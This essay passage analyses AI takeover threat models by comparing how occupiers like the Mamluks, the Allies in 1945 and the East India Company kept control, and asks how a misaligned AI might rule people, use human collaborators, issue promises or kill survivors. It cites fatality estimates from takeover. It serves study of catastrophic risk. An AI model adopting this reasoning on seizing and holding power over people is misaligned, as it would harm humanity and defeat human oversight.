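Some rulers have held power for centuries without ever promising to leave. The Mamluks, soldiers whom Egypt's rulers had bought as slaves, seized power in 1250 and kept it until 1517. The Manchus ruled China from 1644 to 1912. Both put down revolts, but they governed largely through local officials and scholars and adopted much of the local culture. The Mamluks shared their subjects' religion and defended them against the Mongols. An AI trained on human writing might know a country's language and customs better than most foreign governors have. But it would not need food or clean air, so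 its subjects could not assume that what harmed them would also harm it.

An AI could promise self-government without promising to leave, much as the Americans ended the occupation of Japan but kept their bases. People would still need a reason to believe the promise. The Americans had visibly wanted to go home, and their politicians would have lost votes if they had broken their promise.

The strongest reason to believe an AI's promise to spare people might be that keeping it would take so few resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources a victorious AI could eventually obtain, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. However, a defeated population could not check whether the AI had that preference, and breaking the promise would take no more resources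 than keeping it.

Goldstein proposes giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, because a border that both sides recognise could help prevent or limit a war. A victorious AI could in theory leave people a territory instead. People could then see whether the AI stayed out, as Germans could see American troops leaving, but they would have no way to stop it from entering later.

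The lack of a promise might not matter at first, since Germans did not resist in 1945 without one, even in the Soviet zone. But they could still expect a German state of some kind. People living under a permanent AI government might not expect to have their own state again, which would make them more like the Lithuanians, whose country the Soviet Union had annexed.

### A rival, and a cause worth fighting for

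A shared threat would require an enemy people feared more than the AI, such as a second AI with different goals or perhaps a human government. People might then side with the AI as the less dangerous power, as many Germans preferred the Americans to the Soviets. Cortés drew most of his army from peoples who resented Aztec rule, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and dominated them too. People who remembered that might be slower to accept an AI's protection.

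A rival AI would also make resistance more practical, because it could have a reason to help human rebels, as the Allies had helped partisans in occupied Europe. A hostile AI can therefore hardly count on both a shared threat and isolated opponents, since the rival that posed the threat could also support the rebels.

The discredited cause would be even harder to reproduce. In 1945 many Germans associated resistance with the Nazis, and many Japanese blamed their own generals for the defeat. People resisting an AI would be defending themselves against something that had attacked them. They might blame the companies and governments that built it, but that would not make the AI's rule legitimate. They would be more like the Baltic and Ukrainian partisans, whose cause kept its appeal despite mass deportations and executions.

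An AI could try to weaken such a cause through propaganda, or by governing well enough that people saw little reason to risk their lives. Propaganda alone did little for the Werwolf. Good government might work better, but it would mean giving people much of what they wanted, which not every misaligned AI would have a reason to do.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

At the end of 1945 the Americans had about five soldiers in Japan for every thousand inhabitants. The same ratio for eight billion people would require 40 million soldiers, and the common rule of thumb of twenty per thousand would require 160 million. Better surveillance might reduce those numbers considerably. But the Americans in Japan had a cooperative government and police force, and an AI could not assume it would have either.

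Software could take over much of the paperwork, such as running ration lists, issuing permits and checking questionnaires. That might have spared the Americans the trouble of finding German officials who had not been Nazis. But a government also needs people or machines to search houses, repair power lines and unload grain. In late 2026 companies were still testing humanoid robots on simple factory jobs. Nobody had a robot police force that could hold a hostile city, let alone tens of millions of machines and the industry to maintain them.

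For now, an AI would need human helpers. Kokotajlo suggests that the conflict might be between groups of people rather than between humans and robots. One group with AI advisers could defeat another, and by the end the advisers might be the real rulers, using people who obeyed them to suppress those who did not. The Spaniards ruled Peru in a similar way, and the British East India Company governed India largely through Indian soldiers and clerks.

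Some people would probably cooperate with a hostile AI. Germans served as mayors and policemen under all four occupying powers, for a salary, out of ambition, or to get the water running again. More than a billion people already use AI, but their habit of taking its advice is weak evidence of what they would do for a conqueror. A clerk who asks an AI to draft a letter knows that he can ignore the answer, and that his employer and the law are on his side.

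Human helpers would also be a weakness. The East India Company's mutineers were soldiers it had trained and armed. Helpers have families among the people they police, and they can be frightened, as potential mayors in the Rhineland were after the Werwolf shot Oppenhoff. They would also have to trust the AI to keep protecting and feeding them once it no longer needed them. Japanese officials, by contrast, could picture their careers after the Americans left, and many did very well.

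### An AI that needed nobody's consent

One reply is that an AI strong enough to win would soon stop needing people's consent or even their work. The Soviets ruled eastern Germany without its people's consent, although they used German policemen and miners. If an AI had machines that could run mines, farms and power stations and repair one another, it could ignore strikes and resentful officials, and isolated attacks would be only a nuisance. Most explanations of the lack of resistance after 1945 would then matter much less, because they explain why people kept working and obeying.

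It might then have no reason to keep people alive. *But why would the AI kill us?* includes this argument for killing them: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" A reply there puts the chance that a takeover would cause billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than 99. The Allies, by contrast, had a reason to keep Germans and Japanese alive, because they wanted peaceful countries that could feed themselves.

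Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. The AIs might kill people to take or keep power, or people might die as a by-product of rapid industrial growth. A weaker AI would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because survivors would threaten it more, but sparing people might help it keep human allies while it still needed them.

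In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replies that people would fight back if they saw destruction on that scale coming. Either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat, so he sees few stable outcomes in which billions die and the survivors live on quietly. He expects about 89 percent of people to die if an AI takes over. These are personal guesses, but if he is right, a subdued human population like Germany's in 1945 would be unlikely to last.

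Hopelessness discouraged resistance in 1945 because giving up offered a way to survive. Japanese people and Germans in the western zones could usually expect to live if they obeyed the occupiers. In the Warsaw ghetto, by contrast, the Germans had sent most of the people to their deaths by April 1943, and the rest expected to follow. Several hundred poorly armed Jews then attacked German troops with almost no hope of winning. But the revolt came late, partly because many people had not believed at first that deportation meant death, and it did not save most of those who were left.
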